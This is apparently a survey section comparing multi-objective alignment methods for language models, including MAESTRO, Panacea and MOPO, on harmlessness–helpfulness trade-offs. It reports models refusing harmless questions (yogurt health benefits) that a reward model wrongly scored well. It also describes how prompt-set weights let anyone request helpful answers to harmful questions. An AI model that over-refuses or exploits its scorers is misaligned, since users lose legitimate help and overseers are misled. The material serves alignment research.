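
The direct approach trains a separate model for each weighting. Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs only one model per objective. All the models start from the same parameters, and the method then averages them:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₘθₘ

For weights of 0.7 on harmlessness and 0.3 on helpfulness, each parameter of the averaged model is 70% of the harmless model's value plus 30% of the helpful model's. Averaging takes little compute, but the averaged models are never tested during training. A later version of this method, Bone Soups, trains the starting models on blends of the rewards instead of single rewards.

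Panacea (Zhong et al., 2024) trains the model directly on intermediate trade-offs between objectives. It leaves the language model's original matrices fixed and adds a small trainable adapter to each. Each adapter has the form UΣV, where the diagonal matrix Σ scales each learned direction. Panacea puts the preference weights in some of Σ's diagonal entries, so changing them changes every adapter. During training, it samples preference weights from a fixed distribution that covers all trade-offs, with extra emphasis on single objectives.

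Rewards-in-Context, also from 2024, instead puts target scores in the prompt and uses supervised learning, an approach similar to that of Pareto Conditioned Networks.

### How MAESTRO chooses preferences to train on

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) write the weight of each objective in the prompt. Their method, MAESTRO, begins each input with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective and then the user's question. The model needs no extra layers, and changing only that sentence requests a different trade-off.

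The usual way to train such a model maximises its expected performance over a fixed distribution p of preferences:

maximise over θ: E[J_w(π_θ)], with w drawn from p

Here J_w is the average weighted score of the answers the model gives when asked for weights w. This objective can sacrifice a small group of preferences. If a change raises the score by 1 for 90% of the weightings and lowers it by 1 for the other 10%, the average rises by 0.8, so training favours the change. MAESTRO replaces the average with a worst case:

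maximise over θ, minimise over α: E[J_w(π_θ)], with w drawn from Dir(α)

Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution over non-negative weights that sum to one. With two objectives, α = (1, 1) makes all weightings equally likely, (5, 5) favours balanced ones and (0.5, 0.5) favours the extremes. Unequal values shift the distribution towards one objective. Looking for the single worst weighting would make training jump between weightings, whereas a distribution spreads training over a region of them.

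Training starts at α = (1, 1) and alternates between adjusting the distribution and training the model:

1. Draw eight weight vectors from Dir(α) and generate an answer under each, to a different prompt.
2. Give each answer a smoothed rank between 0 and 1 on every objective, by comparison with the other seven, and let R be the weighted sum of its ranks.
3. For each objective i, set αᵢ ← αᵢ exp(−ηĝᵢ), where ĝᵢ is the average of (R − b)(log wᵢ − E[log wᵢ]), b is the batch average of R and η is the step size.
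4. Draw weights from the new distribution for another 64 prompts and train the model on the answers with PPO, using the weighted sum of the objectives' advantages.

If answers score well when objective i has a large weight, ĝᵢ is positive and αᵢ shrinks, so training samples large weights on that objective less often. For example, if ĝ is (0.5, −0.5) and η is 0.1, one update changes α from (1, 1) to (0.95, 1.05). Twenty updates with the same ĝ would reduce the average weight on the first objective from 0.5 to 0.12.

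A low score does not always mean that more training would help. On the original treasure map, the best achievable score is lowest when all the weight is on time, because even a perfect submarine then scores −1. A search for the lowest score would keep choosing this weighting, although fetching the nearest treasure is easy to learn.

The ranks have a similar weakness. If two reward models rank answers in exactly opposite orders, an answer with rank x on one objective has rank 1 − x on the other. With equal weights, R is then 0.5 for every answer, while a model that follows its instructions scores higher when the weights are extreme. The distribution therefore shifts towards balanced weights even when the model already performs as well as possible there. Measuring the gap to the best achievable score would avoid this, but finding that score requires a separate model for each weighting.

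### MAESTRO's results and training cost

Lee and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on three datasets. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails contain questions to an assistant, and many of those in BeaverTails are harmful. Their objectives are harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Reddit TL;DR contains posts to summarise, and its objectives are summary quality and faithfulness to the post. For pairs of objectives, they evaluated each method at eleven evenly spaced weightings.

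The table gives hypervolumes averaged over five training runs. The last column gives the training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, in hours on one A100 processor.

| Method | BeaverTails, harmless–helpful | BeaverTails, humour–helpful | Summaries, quality–faithfulness | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.78 |
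| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.12 |
| Separate model per weighting | – | – | – | 101.94 |

MAESTRO leads Bone Soups by 12% and 27% on the two assistant tasks, well beyond the spread between runs. On summaries, its lead is only 0.008, far less than its standard deviation of 0.11. Plots of the fronts show MAESTRO matching or beating the eleven separate models on the assistant tasks, but the comparison doesn't include hypervolumes for those models.

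On the assistant tasks, delivered utility gives similar results to hypervolume. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO has a delivered utility of 1.32 and Bone Soups 1.12. On the worst-served of the eleven weightings, MAESTRO scores 0.76 and Bone Soups 0.41. On summaries, however, Panacea has the lowest hypervolume but the highest delivered utility, and MAESTRO comes third on delivered utility. MAESTRO also scores lower than Bone Soups on the worst-served weighting there, although its objective is designed to protect that weighting.

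There is little trade-off between the two summarisation goals, summary quality and faithfulness. On answers from a model not yet trained on either reward, their scores order a pair of answers the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Harmlessness and helpfulness scores agree only 26% of the time. When Lee and colleagues replaced the quality scorer with another, MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, and even separate models spread out only slightly. Measuring agreement before training takes little compute and tests whether a steerable model is worth building.

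MAESTRO takes less than half as long to train as any other method in the table, and about an eleventh as long as training eleven separate models. Each separate model takes about 9.3 hours, so MAESTRO takes roughly as long as training for a single weighting. Panacea also trains one network, but Lee and colleagues had to reimplement it and trained it for more passes over the data, which explains part of its longer training time.

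The moving distribution explains only part of MAESTRO's lead. On HH-RLHF's harmlessness and helpfulness, a fixed Dir(5, 5) distribution covered about the same range as MAESTRO, with somewhat lower scores within it. The same distribution caused the front to collapse for humour and helpfulness, where sampling near the extremes worked better. MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs. Its main practical benefit may therefore be that it removes the need to find the right distribution for each new pair of goals.

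### Tolerating a loss on one objective

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, attribute weak compromises to opposing gradients that cancel too early in training. A better policy may exist, but reaching it requires a temporary loss on one objective. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, reduces the penalty for such a loss when the other objectives gain. If an action has a negative advantage Aₖ on objective k, the method computes the gain on the others,

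Sₖ = Σ wⱼAⱼ / ‖w₋ₖ‖, summed over every j other than k

where w₋ₖ is the list of the other weights and ‖w₋ₖ‖ its length. If Sₖ is positive, training multiplies Aₖ by 2/(1 + exp(Sₖ/τ)). The multiplier falls from 1 towards 0 as the gain grows, and τ sets how quickly.

With two objectives, the weight in Sₖ cancels out, so the discount does not depend on how much the user cares about the objective that gains. Suppose harmlessness has a weight of 0.9, and an answer has an advantage of −1 on harmlessness and +2 on helpfulness. The ordinary weighted advantage is −0.7, which makes the answer less likely. With τ = 0.5, the method's listed setting, the negative harmlessness term shrinks to 4% of its size and the total becomes +0.17, so training makes the answer more likely, against the user's stated priority. Tan and colleagues prove that this bias vanishes in the long run, but only if the advantages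 fade as training converges.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. On BeaverTails, its hypervolume was about 31.7% higher than that of Rewards-in-Context. On HH-RLHF with three objectives, its hypervolume was about 19.2, compared with 14.2 for GAPO, a method designed to find updates that improve all objectives together. This 35% increase in hypervolume is equivalent to scores about 11% further from the reference point on each objective.

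They also cite a cosine similarity above 0.9 between weights and scores on BeaverTails as evidence of precise control, but a model that ignored the weights could reach a similarity of 0.90 on the six weightings they used.

### Rewarding progress in hypervolume

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use hypervolume during training as well as for evaluation. After each training step they test the model on validation questions and measure how much hypervolume the result adds to the best results so far. They then multiply all the rewards in the next step by

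0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV is the added hypervolume. The multiplier is 0.5 when the model has made no progress and approaches 2 after a large improvement. This trains a model for one chosen weighting and does not make it steerable.

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. Simple rules scored all three objectives, without a learned reward model. The best case gave accuracy half the weight and used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0%, average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens, and clarity rose from 0.962 to 0.970. Across three algorithms and three weightings, the method improved all three objectives in four of nine comparisons.

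The multiplier applies equally to every objective, so it mainly makes some training steps larger than others without changing the balance between objectives. Standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any common multiplier. Unless the implementation omitted that division, the differences under GRPO are probably due to chance. This problem does not affect the method's results with the other two algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. A second method in the same paper changes the balance by giving more weight to objectives whose gradients contribute most to overall improvement.

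### What a larger hypervolume shows

In Deep Sea Treasure, hypervolume is computed from the actual treasure collected and steps taken. In MAESTRO and Pareto-Lenient Consensus, it is computed from reward model scores, so a larger hypervolume shows that answers score better with those models. Both studies use harmlessness and helpfulness scorers based on GPT-2, which is much smaller and older than the models being trained. The humour score comes from a classifier that, as Lee and colleagues note, gives higher scores to short, casual replies than to long explanations.

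Models trained on HH-RLHF with a large weight on harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training wrongly gave these refusals high scores, while a separate one penalised them. A Pareto front can therefore extend further towards "harmless" because the model refuses more harmless questions.

MAESTRO stayed ahead on both assistant datasets when reward models not used in training scored the answers, but Rewards-in-Context did much worse than it had under the original scorers. MAESTRO's lead therefore doesn't come only from exploiting one pair of scorers, although two reward models trained on similar human judgements may share the same mistakes.

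Tan and colleagues also used another language model to grade answers from 0 to 10. With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 7.49 and GAPO averaged 7.03. But when a user asked whether to skip paying a ticket, the Pareto-Lenient Consensus answer began with "Yes" and called ticket costs a form of unfair taxation. Rewards-in-Context, which had a lower average grade, advised the user to pay. This single example does not overturn the averages, but it shows that a model with a high average can still give bad advice.

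Both studies also derive the reference point from the methods they compare, so one very poor baseline could change every method's hypervolume. Lee and colleagues take the worst score of any method on each objective and subtract a tenth of the range, while Tan and colleagues take the worst values across all their experiments. The hypervolumes in the two papers are therefore not comparable, even where both use BeaverTails.

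### Goals that act as limits

One objection to preference weights is that people do not want to exchange some goals at all. A user may want the most helpful answer that meets a standard of safety, without accepting a little more danger for a little more help. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, also ask what a request for "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice. Their method, MOPO, maximises one objective and sets a floor under each of the others:

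maximise E[p(y ≻ y′)] − τKL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[qₖ(y ≻ y′)] ≥ bₖ for every other objective k

Here y is an answer from the policy π being trained, and y′ is an answer from the policy that produced the data. The probability that people prefer y to y′ is p on the main objective and qₖ on objective k. The penalty keeps π close to the reference policy π_ref, and bₖ is the floor for qₖ. If b is 0.6 for harmlessness, people should judge the new answer more harmless in at least 60% of comparisons.

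MOPO enforces the floors with adjustable multipliers λₖ, as C-MORL does, and favours answers with a high p + Σλₖqₖ. Training finds multipliers that meet each floor, so nobody has to guess how to weight the goals. MOPO also uses a pessimistic estimate of each qₖ, because a limited dataset can make an unsafe policy look acceptable.

The practical version is less strict than the formula suggests because, at regular intervals, it resets each floor to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. With a fraction of 0.9 and an earlier value of 0.60, the new floor is 0.54. If the policy then drops to 0.54, the next floor is about 0.49. The floors limit how fast an objective can decline but do not guarantee a fixed minimum.

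In a test with three objectives, MOPO beat most other methods but was not the safest:

| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| PARM, a preference-conditioned method | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

MOPO's floors apply to average scores, so a model can meet the harmlessness floor even if it gives a dangerous answer to one question, as long as its answers to thousands of ordinary questions are very safe. A weighted sum has the same flaw. A limit that has to hold for every answer requires a check on each one, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, in addition to training on averages.

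Supporters of trade-offs can reply that giving safety absolute priority sacrifices a lot of helpfulness. If any reduction in risk outweighs any amount of help, the best policy may be to refuse every question that carries the slightest risk. A safety floor avoids this, because once the model meets it, training can focus on helpfulness. Someone still has to decide how high the floor should be. Constraints and trade-offs can therefore be combined, by using the Pareto front to compare how much helpfulness is lost at different floors before choosing one.

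### Parts of the front that nobody should use

A network trained to cover the whole Pareto front also learns its extremes. When the goals are harmlessness and helpfulness, one extreme puts no weight on harmlessness. BeaverTails contains many harmful questions, so training at that extreme rewards helpful answers to them. MAESTRO reads the weight for each goal from the prompt, which makes the model easy to steer. Anyone who controls that part of the prompt can therefore also ask for helpful answers to harmful questions.

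A provider could set the weights and prevent users from changing them. This restriction may be enough when the model runs on the provider's computers, if the model ignores similar instructions elsewhere in the user's message. It gives no protection once others can download the model, because the behaviour remains in the model's parameters.

Leaving the unwanted part of the front untrained is safer. A developer could sample only weightings that put at least half the weight on harmlessness and apply the worst-case objective within that range. Lee and colleagues prove their main optimality result for any non-empty set of preference distributions, so it covers this restriction. Mousa and colleagues use a related design for their four-legged robot, with fixed weights for posture and foot contact.

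Published comparisons would penalise a developer whose model cannot produce dangerous answers. Hypervolume can depend heavily on the ends of the front, so such a model could score lower than one that can produce them, even if it were better at every setting a responsible provider would offer. It would be fairer to measure hypervolume only over the permitted range, using the same range for every method.

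Length, tone and humour are easier to leave adjustable. A reply that is too short mainly inconveniences the user who receives it, and that user can ask again. Lu and colleagues chose goals of this kind, balancing accuracy, brevity and clarity in mathematics.

### Who chooses the weights

Vamplew et al. and Hayes et al. argue that engineers should not choose the trade-off alone. Engineers are usually not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for the system once it is in use. A self-driving car's travel time, energy use and risk of harm, for example, affect passengers, other road users, animals and property owners differently.

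One proposal is a cycle of review and adjustment. The system first learns policies for many possible preferences, then uses the one that best fits the current preferences, and a responsible overseer reviews the results. If the results are bad because the trade-off was wrong, the overseer can select a different policy without retraining. If an important goal was missing, the designers have to change the system itself.

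Some choices must be made too quickly for a person to review them first. In one example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should recognise its uncertainty and ask a person or shut down safely. But if the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision afterwards.

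A language model that takes its preference weights from the prompt suits this cycle because a new trade-off takes effect immediately. But this also makes the weights easy to change, so access to them needs to be controlled. A provider could let users adjust humour, require an administrator's approval for changes to safety settings, and record every change. Without that record, a reviewer could not establish which trade-off produced a harmful answer.

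Another reason to let users choose the trade-off is that people disagree about values. Vamplew and colleagues cite evidence that moral priorities differ between cultures and political groups, and that philosophers disagree too. They conclude that nobody can be expected to specify an AI system's goals correctly in one attempt, and that priorities will change anyway. If no single weighting is right for everyone, a fixed compromise imposes one group's priorities on everyone else. A steerable model can serve both a user who wants blunt, detailed answers and one who wants cautious answers.

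This argument holds only if users understand what they are choosing. MAESTRO trains on the raw scores, so doubling the scale of one reward model would change the meaning of every weighting. A weighting of "80% harmless" does not mean that 80% of the answers are harmless, or that harmlessness makes up 80% of the score. Users would understand the choice better if they saw sample answers at several settings instead of being asked for percentages.

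Disagreement about values also does not give each user authority over risks to other people. If a user who prefers jokes to detail chooses badly, the effects fall mostly on that user. But help with a weapon can endanger other people, who have no say in the weights. The pluralist case is therefore strongest for settings that mainly affect the user, while limits that protect others need a decision by someone accountable to them.
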